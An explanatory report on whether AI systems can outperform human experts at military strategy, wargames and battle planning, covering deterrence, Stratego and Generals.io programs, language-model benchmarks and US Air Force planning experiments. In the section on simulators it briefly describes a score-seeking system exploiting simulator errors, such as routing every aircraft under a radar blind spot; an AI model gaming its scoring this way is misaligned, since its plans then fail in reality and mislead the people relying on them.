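# Can AI exceed human experts in military strategy and weapons design, and what would that do to deterrence?

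## What would it mean for AI to exceed human experts in a military domain?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort intelligence, plan supply, steer drones and simulate weapons, all of which once needed a trained person. Some systems are specialised programs that learn a single task, such as playing a game or flying an aircraft. Others are language models, which learn from text to answer, reason and plan in words, and will attempt almost any task a person can describe. Defence ministries and AI companies want to know whether such systems can do military work better than the best people, and how rival states would behave if AI could.

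Pruet, Makanju and colleagues at the AI company OpenAI interviewed senior national security figures for *AI and International Security* (2026). The paper lists open technical questions, including what would let AI exceed humans at devising strategy and courses of action (plans that state which forces do what, where and when to solve a military problem). It links the answer to the possibility of decisive advantage, a military lead large enough that rivals cannot resist or retaliate effectively. One interviewee, the retired general Jack Shanahan, described decision-makers torn between hearing that "this will end the human race" and that "this can't add 4 digit numbers".

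The question has become practical because general AI capability is improving quickly. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, in human working time. Its original chart showed that length doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). After inspecting internal data at the AI company Anthropic, METR estimated that by October 2026 the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported. Outsiders have to take that estimate largely on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic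 in October 2026* (2026). Weapons change more slowly. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) gives the example of the American Columbia-class submarine, which went into construction in 2020 and should serve until late in the century.

### Levels of war and the logic of deterrence

Soldiers divide war into three levels. The tactical level is fighting an engagement, such as a dogfight. The operational level is arranging engagements into a campaign, as a staff does when it sequences air strikes, landings and supply convoys. The strategic level is choosing the political aims and means of the war, as a cabinet does when it decides whether to fight at all. Success at one level does not guarantee success at the level above. American forces won most of their battles in Vietnam, but the United States still lost the war. An AI system that flies better than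 any pilot may therefore be of no use to the cabinet.

Deterrence means preventing an action by a credible threat that its cost will exceed its gain. A little algebra makes the parts visible. Let G be what an attacker would gain from success, s the chance of success, C the cost the defender threatens to impose, and p the chance that the defender really imposes it. Attack looks worthwhile when

sG > pC.

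The defender's capability determines C, and its credibility is p. Deterrence by denial lowers s by making the attack likely to fail, while deterrence by punishment raises p or C. If success is certain, the prize is worth 10 and the threatened cost is 100, the attacker should hold back once it puts the chance of retaliation above 10%, which is why nuclear threats can work even when they are not very believable. Leaders are poor calculators, and fear or pride can override the calculation. Every term is the attacker's own estimate, so an AI system could weaken deterrence by changing the real balance of forces, or merely by persuading a leader that the balance has changed.

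Between nuclear powers, C depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after an enemy's first strike. Pruet and colleagues note that the difficulty of finding missile submarines is central to the deterrents of three NATO countries and Russia. A counterforce strike targets an enemy's weapons, above all its nuclear forces, rather than its cities. It would push C towards zero if it destroyed every submarine, silo and bomber, but if it missed a single submarine, the attacker could lose several cities.

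Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict, up to nuclear use. Governments can escalate deliberately or unintentionally, for example by using heavier weapons or by spreading the fighting to new territory.

### Three tests of exceeding an expert

The simplest test is whether an AI system can beat the best available humans in a head-to-head contest, either a game or a simulated engagement. The program AlphaGo passed this test at the board game Go in 2016, far earlier than many knowledgeable people had thought possible, according to Pruet and colleagues.

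A program's win over human players does not necessarily show that it has better judgement than experts. Its opponents may have been competent players rather than champions. The program may have won because it reacted in milliseconds or saw parts of the map that its opponents could not. Luck also matters in short matches: when two equal players play five games, each has about a 19% chance of winning at least four. In a wargame (a simulated conflict in which players make decisions and rules or umpires settle the results), the umpire's beliefs about war can also decide the winner.

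Most staff work ends in a document, so experts have to judge its quality. AI exceeds human experts at this work if judges who do not know who wrote what rate the AI's documents above those of other experts. OpenAI's benchmark GDPval applies this method to civilian jobs, with 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. A specialist sees the task and two unlabelled pieces of work, one from a model and one from a human professional, and ranks them, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. In September 2025 the leading model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human in 47.6% of comparisons in a blind test of 220 tasks, according to Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025). That figure includes ties, so the human's work won outright in the other 52.4%. Several generations of models have followed, so the result is now useful mainly as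 an example of how to read such scores. A model rated "as good as or better" than the human in 50% of comparisons may have won fewer than half of them.

Blind judging is particularly weak for military purposes because a plan can impress expert judges and still fail in combat. The paper *GDPval* (2025) acknowledges that expert graders often weigh structure, style, format and aesthetics as well as correctness. They may therefore favor a campaign plan that is clear, well laid out and faithful to doctrine, even if it would lead a brigade into a minefield. They may also mark down a better plan if their training has given them wrong assumptions about the next war.

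A physical result is much harder to dispute. The AI system achieves something no expert has, and a real-world measurement confirms it. Protein structure is the standard example. Generous and colleagues report that between 1994 and 2016, accuracy on the most complex proteins in the field's regular competition rose only from about 14% to 32%. At that rate, researchers would not have matched the accuracy of the program AlphaFold until the 2070s. Its predicted structures are nearly indistinguishable from experimental measurements. They also cite nearly 400,000 new stable inorganic compounds, more than a century's worth of discoveries at the old pace. That claim is weaker, because the compounds' stability was predicted by calculation, and a predicted material passes the physical test only when a laboratory makes it.

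Mathematics is a useful contrast because a proof can be checked without a laboratory. In November 2026, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that Anthropic's model Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers. They reportedly wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. If the report is accurate, that check settles most doubts about whether the result is right, but it doesn't show how much of the credit belongs to Claude. Credit is also hard to divide in military research, where researchers can often measure only uplift, the increase in what a person or group can achieve with AI compared with the tools they already had.

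No program of this kind can check whether a warhead works. A novel weapon, one that uses a design or effect no state has fielded, has to work on a test range. A strategy can be given a full physical test only in a war.

### Conditions that favour AI

Pruet and colleagues draw a broad lesson from the decade of research that ended with AlphaGo: wherever people can measure success, deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers) will solve the problem, given enough computing power and data. They work at a company that sells AI and are generalising from successes, and in war the claim depends mostly on having enough data. How well the lesson applies to a military task depends on five conditions: known rules, trials that are easy to repeat, fast and accurate scoring, a simulator close to reality, and an opponent whose adaptation a computer can simulate.

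When the rules are known, a program can improve through self-play, which means playing against copies of itself. It can get through more games in a week than a human could in many lifetimes. But somebody has to be able to write down which moves are legal and what each one does, which is easy for a missile's range and difficult for an ally's patience.

When trials are cheap, it can be worth testing ideas that are very unlikely to work. Generous and colleagues imagine six mathematicians, each on $20,000 a month, who together produce one promising idea a year for factoring large numbers, the problem on which much encryption depends. Each idea would cost over a million dollars and still be a long shot. AI agents, they suggest, could generate and test a thousand candidate algorithms for a few hundred dollars. On those figures, the AI would be worth running even if each of its attempts were a million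 times less likely to succeed than one of the mathematicians' ideas. The figures are illustrative, and testing is this cheap only because a factorisation can be checked with one multiplication. They also count shaped charges (a type of explosive warhead) and new methods of detecting undersea vehicles among the problems with inexpensive checks, which is harder to accept because both need physical trials unless engineers already have a simulation they trust.

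Scoring has to be fast enough for the system to learn from it and accurate enough for it to learn the right thing. Recent measurements suggest how much this matters. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added tasks that call for judgement when they updated METR's chart in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America reports that METR staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models fell short of humans at scoring philosophical arguments, even as progress on checkable tasks continued. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks select for tasks a machine can mark, and so badly overstate what AI does in messy real work.

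OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives internal estimates of how often the company's agents succeed at research tasks of two to four hours. The rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October, which is fast progress on real work. But success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models. Code is fairly easy to check, so ease of checking cannot fully explain these differences.

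Simulators allow trials that would be too slow or too dangerous in reality. AI can provide surrogate models, which are fast, learned approximations of a slow simulation or physical test. Generous and colleagues cite a weather model, FourCastNet, that reportedly runs 45,000 times faster than traditional simulation, and they treat weather as representative of the physics calculations behind conventional and nuclear weapons. But weapons models are harder to check than weather models, because forecasters can compare a forecast with the next day's weather, whereas explosive nuclear testing largely stopped in the 1990s and modern navies rarely fight each other. Errors in a simulator are also worse than random noise, because a system that searches for the best score will find and exploit them. For example, if a simulated radar cannot detect aircraft below a certain height, the system will plan for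 every aircraft to fly below it.

Pruet and colleagues describe "trap" structures, in which a move looks attractive and turns bad only several decisions later. Rearranging supply lines is a classic case. A side that can reliably look further ahead can set traps that its opponent cannot see, so a modest gain in planning depth might produce a sudden jump in results. This works as long as the planner has a fair idea of the enemy's possible replies, but real enemies also invent new ones, and some will have studied the planner.

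### Allocating aircraft and opening a second front

Consider a staff that must allocate aircraft to targets for one night. In the simplest textbook version all aircraft are alike, target j has value V_j, each aircraft sent against it has a chance p_j of destroying it, and the staff sends n_j aircraft. The expected value left standing is

S = Σ V_j (1 − p_j)^n_j,

and the task is to make S as small as possible. Take two targets worth 10 and 6, three aircraft, and a 50% chance per aircraft. Sending all three against the richer target leaves 7.25. Sending two against it and one against the other leaves 5.5, the best available. A person can do this in a minute. With 100 different aircraft and 30 targets there are more than 10^147 possible allocations, and intuition is no longer much help.

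This task suits a computer well. The rules governing range, fuel and weapon loads are known, and each trial takes very little computing time and can be scored immediately. The score's accuracy depends on the inputs. The p_j come from tests and past strikes, and an enemy who deploys decoys will make them inaccurate, though a planner can simulate much of what air defences might do in one night. A commander sets the V_j and must know the campaign's purpose to do so.

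Stalin pressed his Western allies from 1941 to open a second front, and they landed in Normandy in June 1944. Historians still argue over whether a landing in 1943 would have shortened the war or failed on the beaches, and nobody can rerun 1943 to find out. No fixed rules determine when a neutral country will join a war, when an ally will make a separate peace or how many deaths a public will accept. A decision to open a second front can be scored only years later, and the best date may differ depending on whether the aim is a quicker victory, fewer casualties or a better position in peace negotiations. A faithful simulator would have to model several governments, including an enemy that can shift divisions, offer terms to one of its opponents or escalate.

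Parts of the decision do meet the conditions. Port capacity, shipping tonnage and the supply of landing craft can all be calculated, and AI may eventually do this better than any military staff, but the choice itself would remain as hard as before.

The main military domains have very different profiles under the same check. The entries below describe the tasks, not what any system has achieved at them so far.

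| Domain | Known rules | Cheap repeated trials | Fast, truthful scoring | Simulator close to reality | Opponent a computer can simulate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| War-like games | Yes | Yes | Yes | The game is its own simulator | Yes |
| Battle planning | Partly | In simulation | Fast, but of doubtful truth | Partly | Partly |
| Air combat and drone flying | Mostly | In simulation | Yes | Good for flight, weaker for sensors | For short engagements |
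| Cyber operations | Mostly | Yes | Yes, for breaking in | Often, with a copy of the target's software | Partly |
| Strategy | No | No | No | No | Barely |
| Conventional and nuclear weapons design | Mostly, from physics | In simulation | Fast in simulation, slow on the range | Varies by weapon | No opponent until countermeasures appear |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Partly | Rarely | Slow | Partly | No opponent until countermeasures appear |

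Humans will not necessarily stay ahead in a domain with a row of poor entries, because people also learn badly from rare, slow and ambiguous feedback. A general may help to plan only one or two major wars in a career. Where conditions are worst for the machine, the human record may also be weak, and the same conditions would make it hard to tell whether the machine or the human was better.

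## Can AI beat the best humans at war-like games?

War-like games give AI its best chance against human experts, because the rules are fixed, programs can practise many times and results are clear. Chess and Go programs overtook people years ago, but players in those games see the whole board, while commanders never see the whole battlefield. Games of imperfect information, which hide things that matter, such as the opponent's pieces, are closer to war and were much harder for computers. In the past few years, specialised programs have beaten the top human players at Stratego, Fog of War chess and Generals.io. Language models have done far worse at similar tasks, although the published tests used models from 2025.

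Armies have long used such games. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2026) traces hidden-piece chess back to Kriegsspiel, a wargame the Prussian army used for training in the early 19th century.

### Why any fixed plan can be beaten

In 1921 the mathematician Émile Borel described the simplest model of the problem, a game now known as Colonel Blotto. Two commanders secretly divide their troops among several battlefields. The commander with more troops on a field wins it, and whoever wins more fields wins the game.

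Suppose each side divides ten units among three fields. The plan (5,5,0) beats (1,2,7) by winning the first two fields. (1,2,7) beats (0,6,4) on the first and third fields, and (0,6,4) beats (5,5,0) on the second and third. Each plan therefore beats one of the others and loses to the other, as in rock, paper, scissors.

Every other fixed plan has the same weakness. With ten units on three fields, at least one field must hold four or more. An opponent who knows the plan can abandon that field and win the other two by dividing all ten units between them.

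A player therefore has to be unpredictable, and to be unpredictable in the right proportions. Let a, b and c be the chances of playing (5,5,0), (1,2,7) and (0,6,4), and count a win as +1 and a loss as −1. The player's average result is

c − b against (5,5,0),
a − c against (1,2,7),
b − a against (0,6,4).

These three numbers add up to zero, so if one is positive, another must be negative, and an opponent who notices the pattern will choose the plan that gives the negative number. All three are zero only when a = b = c = 1/3. A player who chose (5,5,0) half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time would lose an average of a quarter of a point per game to (0,6,4).

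Playing each plan a third of the time is safe only if the opponent is limited to the same three. There are 66 ways to divide ten units among three fields, and one of them, (2,7,1), beats all three plans in the circle. Other plans, such as (3,0,7), beat (2,7,1), so safe play in the full game needs a wider mix. A safe mix guarantees that a player at least breaks even on average, but it may earn less from a weak opponent than a plan aimed at that opponent's mistakes.

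A computer can work out the safe mix for 66 plans almost instantly, but it can't find one for Stratego by listing every option. In this board wargame, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of different ranks in one of more than 10^33 possible ways. A piece's identity stays secret until it fights, and a player wins by capturing the enemy's flag.

### How a program learns to play against hidden pieces

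*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, a Stratego program that combines self-play, a model of the opponent's hidden pieces, and search.

Training starts with random play and uses no human games. One neural network learns to arrange the pieces, and another learns to move them and predict who will win. The program plays against itself and makes the decisions that led to wins more likely. When information is hidden, this simple procedure can cycle through the same strategies, as in the Blotto example. A program that usually plays (5,5,0) learns to beat itself with (0,6,4), then to beat that with (1,2,7), and then returns to (5,5,0), which beats (1,2,7).

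Ataraxos reduces the cycle with a penalty that pulls its play towards randomness. The penalty and the size of each update to the networks both start large and shrink as training goes on. When the researchers relaxed the penalty too quickly, the program improved fast at first, but then it lost its variety and stopped learning, and its play was often easy to exploit.

After self-play, the researchers train another network to estimate the identities of the opponent's hidden pieces. They can do this because the computer recorded every piece in the practice games and can check each estimate against that record. The network generates complete arrangements of the opponent's pieces, producing likelier ones more often.

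A small calculation shows what such an estimate involves. Suppose one in five unknown pieces is strong, strong pieces advance boldly 60% of the time, and weak pieces do so 10% of the time as a bluff. When a piece advances boldly, the chance that it is strong rises from 20% to

(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 60%.

If weak pieces bluffed 30% of the time, the same advance would raise the chance to only 33%. How much a move reveals depends on what the opponent would have done with different pieces, so a hidden-information program cannot evaluate a position in isolation, as a chess program can.

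On each turn, Ataraxos draws a sample of likely enemy arrangements. It tries each candidate move against them, plays the game forward with its own network moving both sides, and averages the predicted results. Then it adjusts its move probabilities, as it would in one step of training, and picks a move at random according to the new probabilities. During its main match, the search looked 40 turns ahead, ran 1,000 trial continuations and took about 1.26 seconds per move.

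Sampling makes this computationally feasible. The best poker programs of the previous decade used methods that need more computation as the number of hidden possibilities grows. Those methods were practical for Texas hold'em, which has only 1,326 possible two-card hands, but they would be infeasible for Stratego.

### Ataraxos against the Stratego champion

DeepNash, an earlier Stratego program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, reached the top three on the online platform Gravon in 2022 but never consistently beat elite humans, according to Infobae's *Una IA le ganó al mejor jugador de Stratego de la historia* (2026). It learned through self-play and used little search during a game.

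In July 2025, the AI Ataraxos played 20 games of Stratego against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion who had spent over 600 weeks at the top of the rankings. It won 15, lost one and drew four. Clubic's *Après les échecs et le Go, l'IA fait tomber Stratego* reports that *Nature* published the result in its 1 October 2026 issue.

The match was well designed. Niemeijer played over three weeks, which gave him time to rest and prepare, and he received a bonus for each win or draw. He also knew that the program would not adapt to him, and he could look for its weaknesses between games. Excluding draws, the program would score 15–1 or better against an equal player about once in 3,900 matches. The calculation is only exact if the games were independent, which Sokota and colleagues acknowledge they were not, but luck is still a poor explanation. The program also won 38 of 40 demonstration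 games against attendees at the 2025 world championship.

Reaction speed matters much less in a turn-based game than in a dogfight, but it still mattered somewhat here. Each side had 15 minutes plus three free seconds per move, and a program that needs little more than a second never runs short of time. Still, this was about as clean as a head-to-head test gets, because both sides had the same kind of information and the opponent was a real champion.

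Ataraxos also plays differently from people. It uses some popular bluffs less often, takes risks that experienced players usually avoid, and holds on to pieces that they often sacrifice early, according to Spider's Web's *AI nauczyła się blefować. Najlepsi ludzie nie dali jej rady* (2026). Gabriele Farina, one of the researchers, told MIT News that a person may panic when their most valuable piece is exposed, whereas the program doesn't overcorrect and give away its secrets, Infobae reports. The program doesn't need to understand human psychology to play this way, because self-play will produce bluffing in a game where bluffing improves the results.

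Ataraxos trained on 163 million games, almost as many as 900 people would play if each played ten a day for 50 years. That was about a thirtieth as many games as DeepNash's training run used, at roughly a five-hundredth of the computing cost. Infobae puts the cost of training Ataraxos at under $8,000 and the cost of repeating DeepNash's training at $3 million to $4.5 million. Leaving aside the salaries of the people who wrote the software, a small university group could afford the Ataraxos run, so any advantage a state gained from this kind of program might not last long.

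The researchers applied the same design to other games. In Barrage Stratego, a faster version with eight pieces a side, the AI won all four of its 50-game series against three of the four top-ranked players. It also set new records for AI programs in the cooperative card game Hanabi and beat the leading programs at dou dizhu, a Chinese card game in which two players team up against a third. The method is fairly general, although the AI had to be trained separately for each game.

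### Fog of War chess and Generals.io

Fog of War chess uses ordinary chess pieces, but players see only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to. The game has no check or checkmate, and a player wins by capturing the king. Zhang and Sandholm built Obscuro, a program that relies on search instead of training through self-play.

Obscuro keeps a list of every position consistent with what it has seen. The list may contain a million positions, and Obscuro samples at most a few hundred of them. It builds a tree of possible moves from this sample and calculates a mix of moves for each side that the other would find hard to exploit. It then extends the tree where play is likely to go and recalculates, repeating both steps until its time runs out. Stockfish, a strong program for ordinary chess, estimates how good each new position would be if all the pieces were visible.

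Each player must think about what the other knows, so the calculation has to stop somewhere. Two completely different positions can be connected by nine levels of "I think that you think". Obscuro ignores the deeper levels, a shortcut its designers concede is not always sound in theory, though it works well in practice. They also found that too much randomness hurt its play. A version that chose randomly among at most three moves, and only when its calculations suggested this was safe, scored 70% against a version that randomized more freely.

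In a 20-game match against the player ranked first on chess.com in August 2024, Obscuro won 16 and lost 4. If the two were equally strong, a result at least that lopsided in either direction would occur about 1.2% of the time. Obscuro also won 97 of 100 completed games against weaker players. But each side had only three minutes per game plus two seconds per move, the usual pace for this version of chess, so the match doesn't show how the top-ranked player would do with an hour to think.

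Generals.io resembles a military campaign more closely. Two armies expand across a grid of up to 23 by 23 squares, capture castles that produce more troops, and try to take the enemy's base. Both sides move at the same time, every half second. Each player sees only the area around their own territory, plus a scoreboard with both sides' total land and troops. A player can feint on one flank, send an army through areas the enemy can't see, and strike from behind.

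Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained a single network for seven days on four graphics processors. They used no human games and rewarded the network only for winning or losing. Plain self-play failed at first because an untrained network moving at random almost never finds a distant enemy base, so it has nothing to learn from. The researchers therefore started with the two bases two to six squares apart and widened the gap in stages.

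The program then competed in the game's public rankings for two months and came first in all ten weekly tables. By 20 September 2026 its record was 189–67 against the player the community regards as the best ever, and 32–18 against the other top-rated human. The first record is a 74% win rate over 256 games, which is very strong evidence that the program is better. The second, a 64% win rate over 50 games, is good evidence of an advantage but only a rough guide to its size.

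This program has no separate network for estimating what is hidden, but something similar seems to have developed inside it. The researchers divided the map into 64 patches and examined which ones part of the network weighted most heavily. After the armies had met, but before the program had seen the enemy base, the top patch was the right one on 32% of turns, compared with 1.6% for a random guess.

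It is harder than in Stratego to tell how much of the win comes from judgement. The half-second turns stop the program from making hundreds of moves a second, but a human still has to read the map, decide and click twice a second for several minutes. Generals.io also has only several thousand active players, and nobody spends a career preparing for it as an officer prepares for war.

### Language models do worse

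Language models, by contrast, usually receive a game as a description in a prompt. Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues (2026), in *Not Yet*, entered a range of models in a Blotto tournament against more than 200 human volunteers. Each player divided 100 campaign trips among nine states, and every plan played every other plan once. Humans took all the top ten places, both when each model submitted one plan and when models submitted as many plans as the humans did.

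The best human plans put most of their trips into about five states and a few into each of the rest. One volunteer's plan, (4,13,3,17,21,3,21,5,13), came first in two of the three tournaments, including one with only human players. Many of the models' plans were formulaic. When there were equal numbers of human and model plans, 27% of the models' plans were close to an even split, compared with 7% of the humans'. Among the models' allocations, 43% ended in the digit 1, probably because 100 divided by nine is about 11.

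The best models did better than the headline suggests. In that last tournament, each of the 414 plans played 413 matches. Human plans averaged about 238 points and model plans about 175, as calculated from the models' published scores. Small, weak models lowered the model average, but Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 294, xAI's Grok 4 about 291 and OpenAI's GPT-5 277, all well above the human average. The best humans were still well ahead, with a top score of 357, but they were not experts. The organisers had recruited the volunteers through YouTube and social networks, and their median age was 23.

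The tournament also rewarded a different skill from Ataraxos's. Each entrant submitted a single fixed plan, which any opponent who knew it could have beaten. The winning plans did well because they suited the way the other entrants tended to play.

*WGSR-Bench* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to military work and includes specialists. Its 1,208 questions, drawn from a Chinese wargaming platform with over 400,000 recorded battles, require players to read a battlefield, understand an opponent and propose a plan. About 150 people took part, and the elite group included national-level players and instructors in military strategy.

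| Task | Strongest human group | Weaker or average humans | Best model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the battlefield | 79.9 (all humans) | No separate score | 58.2 (Doubao-v1) |
| Understanding the opponent | 85.7 | 77.9 | 49.1 (DeepSeek R1) |
| Proposing a plan | 92.3 | 45.0 | 60.0 (GPT-4.1) |

The models were worst at understanding opponents, where even ordinary participants beat them by nearly 29 points. On planning, GPT-4.1 beat average humans but finished far behind the elite group. The planning scores are less trustworthy than the others because a language model, Qwen 2.5 VL, graded them. A model from the same family scored only 51.1 on the test, which suggests that the grader was a weaker planner than the military instructors whose plans it judged. Yin and colleagues also had one language model play the wargame itself, with hand-written functions to carry out its plans. Averaged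 over 16 scenarios, it won about 40% of its games against the platform's demonstration programs.

Specialised programs and language models differ mainly in what they have practised. Ataraxos played 163 million games with one set of rules, adjusting its networks to win. A language model comes to a new game without that practice, and reading the rules doesn't change its network. In the Blotto tournament, models had to name a single plan and justify it. An even split is easy to justify, which may be one reason so many chose it, but an opponent can predict a plan that follows from an obvious argument. Ataraxos, however, can't read an order, explain a move or play another game such as draughts.

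This gap may have narrowed already. Both tests used models from 2025, and neither let a model practise. A current model with permission to run code could write a Blotto simulator, generate many opponents and test thousands of plans before answering. It could even train a specialised program, since the code for the Generals.io player has been published. Dagaev and colleagues accept that different prompts, repeated attempts or feedback could change their result.

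### What carries over to war

Sokota and colleagues claim that their approach suits many strategic problems for which people can build "fast, accurate simulators". Some military problems fit that description. A commander with ten air-defence batteries and three bases to protect is playing something close to Blotto. If the batteries always stand in the same places, an enemy with satellite pictures will strike where the defences are weakest. A program could work out how often to use each deployment, when to move the batteries and where decoys would help most, and would probably do so better than a staff that had fallen into habits.

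These victories depended on assumptions that fail in larger military problems, the first being that the rules are known and fixed. Straka and colleagues checked their simulator by replaying 10,000 real games of Generals.io, and it matched the original on every square of every turn. Nobody can check a simulator of war this way, because two battles with the same forces may end differently due to weather, morale or a broken radio, and both sides change their weapons and tactics as they fight.

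The hidden information in war is also different. A Stratego player doesn't know which enemy piece is the marshal, but does know that the enemy starts with 40 pieces and how many are of each rank. The network that estimates hidden pieces chooses from that list. In war, the list of possibilities may be wrong. A mix of plans that is safe against every attack a staff has thought of can fail completely against another one, just as (2,7,1) beats all three plans in the Blotto example. Ataraxos also searches ahead by assuming that its opponent will play as it would, but an enemy government has its own fears and domestic politics and may act differently.

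War also has no clear winning condition, such as capturing a flag. In all three of these contests, one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss, and the guarantee behind a safe mix depends on that. Two governments at war may both lose, and they usually share an interest in stopping before the fighting becomes nuclear. A program trained only to win would ignore that interest unless someone included it in the score. Allies complicate matters further. In Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, Meta's program Cicero reached the top 10% of players in an online league but did not clearly surpass the best, according to Clubic.

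The practice that games provide is the hardest thing to replace when preparing an AI for war. Even in Generals.io, where it is clear who won, the program could learn almost nothing from full-sized games until its designers had given it easier ones. Wars are far rarer than games, and it is much less clear what to learn from them.

An army could measure how much of this skill carries over outside a fixed game by putting a trained program into a wargame against officers who had studied its earlier play, then changing the rules halfway through without warning. The rules stayed the same throughout training and the matches against the two Generals.io players, the chess.com champion and Niemeijer.

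## Can AI plan battles better than military staffs?

AI tools already draft battle plans much faster than military staffs. In one US Air Force experiment, the best tool's plans were also about twice as likely to be workable as those of the human planners. But the planners were deliberately put under stress and were working partly outside their own field, and a workable plan will not necessarily defeat an enemy. There is still very little evidence that AI plans would win more battles.

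### Which part of the staff's work AI takes over

A commander tells the staff what the operation must achieve. Intelligence officers estimate where the enemy is and what it will probably do. Planners then sketch a few courses of action, and the staff plays each one through on a map while one officer proposes the enemy's best replies. The staff compares their likely losses, timing and risks, then recommends one. Once the commander has chosen, the staff writes orders for every unit involved.

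Most of the tools in the tests below take over the job of sketching possible plans. In Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Colonel John Ohlund, who leads the Air Force team behind the tests, gives the example of a bomber that can approach its target from several directions. Each route has its own risks and needs a different mix of refuelling, surveillance, cyber support and attacks on air defences. With four routes, three take-off times, three refuelling plans and five possible escorts, a single bomber has 180 possible plans. A staff may have time to write up three of them, while a program can generate all 180 and discard those in which the bomber would run out of fuel.

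Generating courses of action is only a small part of planning. Ohlund's team counts it as one of 13 steps, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*.

### How much time the tools save

In 2025, the Air Force ran three experiments called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In DASH-2, seven teams of developers, six of them from companies, spent two weeks building tools to match weapons to targets. Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that the tools made recommendations in under ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as people working without them. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour.

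Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the same programme, gave reporters a different comparison. Human staff wrote three plans in about 16 minutes, while the AI tools wrote ten in roughly eight seconds, about 400 times the rate (Breaking Defense, *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*, 2025).

Researchers at China's National University of Defence Technology claim a smaller gain. They tested a system built around a language model against five military experts in a simulated beach landing. The system shortened the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting by 43%, according to the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber. This figure covers a whole decision cycle, which may be why it is so much smaller than the American ones.

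How much time AI saves by drafting plans faster depends on how much of the total time drafting takes. If a headquarters needs two hours to go from a warning to finished orders, and spends 19 minutes of that drafting plans, using AI to cut the drafting to one minute would shorten the whole process by 15%.

Someone also has to read the results. In DASH-2, the most productive tools generated about 300 solutions per problem, which would take an officer five hours to review at one minute each. In practice, software would have to choose a few to show the commander, and the quality of that selection would matter much more than the number of solutions generated.

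### Whether the plans would work

Henley, who writes for the Air Force, reports that the DASH-2 software was about as accurate as people. But General Claude told reporters that some of the AI's plans were not viable, and that the errors were subtle, such as failing to pick the right sensor for the weather. Both accounts can be true, because human staffs also write plans that would fail.

In one case, changing a single algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. If errors occur independently, a list of ten recommendations would be error-free only about 3% of the time at 70% validity, compared with 35% at 90%. Subtle errors take expertise to find, so the inexperienced staffs that would gain most from such a tool may be the least able to check its output.

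DASH-3 followed in September 2025, with American, Canadian and British personnel. The problems ranged from planning an air strike to protecting a disabled Navy vessel adrift. The best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid 97% of the time. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their options met the same standard, Henley reports.

That is a large gap, but it compares the best machine with typical human performance. Choosing the best of several tools after the test overstates the machines' ability. For example, if seven tools all had a true success rate of 70% and the Air Force marked 30 plans from each, the highest score would average about 80%. Such luck cannot plausibly explain a score of 97%. Still, a fair comparison would set the best tool against the best human team, or the average tool against the average team, and the Air Force's figures provide neither.

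The Air Force graded the plans itself. Neither Henley nor Breaking Defense reports whether the graders knew which plans came from machines, how many people took part or how many plans they wrote. Neither describes an enemy that adapted to the plans. The general's example of a subtle error involved weather, but weather played only a limited part because the simulation could not fully include it. Controllers had to add events such as airfield closures by hand.

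Ohlund acknowledged that the organisers gave people one hour to solve problems outside their normal training and deliberately put them under pressure. Most knew air operations best, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. To let outside companies take part, the organisers also had the personnel use unclassified approximations of their normal classified networks and data.

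Both sides received about 20 pages of briefing documents, including tables of how well different missiles and jammers perform. People often forgot or misremembered the details. "The computer does not forget," Ohlund said. But the company behind the best tool had reformatted every spreadsheet and translated all the written guidance so that its software could use them. In a war, somebody would have to keep doing this as the data changed, and the times of 19 minutes and less than one minute don't include that work.

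The 48% figure may also understate how useful the human staffs were, because a commander needs only one viable plan. If a staff offers three options and each has an independent 48% chance of being viable, at least one will be viable 86% of the time. The true figure is probably lower, because a single misunderstanding can ruin all three. The commander also still has to recognise which option is viable.

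DASH-3 is good evidence that a well-prepared tool makes fewer mistakes than hurried people facing unfamiliar problems. This is useful because those conditions are common in battle. But a "viable" plan is not necessarily a good one. A plan to attack a bridge can have enough fuel, the right bombs and a safe route home, and still waste aircraft because the enemy has already crossed. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, described some of the AI's plans as "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point for people to build on.

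The Chinese experiment provides even less evidence about quality. Besides the time saved, DonanımHaber reports that the system recalled critical information with over 90% accuracy under heavy electronic jamming and, without being asked, proposed sending scouts to check for an ambush. These are useful skills for a staff officer, but they do not show that the landing went better. The human team was also small, with only five members. CW Pakistan says they had an average of 12 years of service and experience in amphibious warfare research, which is not the same as having commanded a landing.

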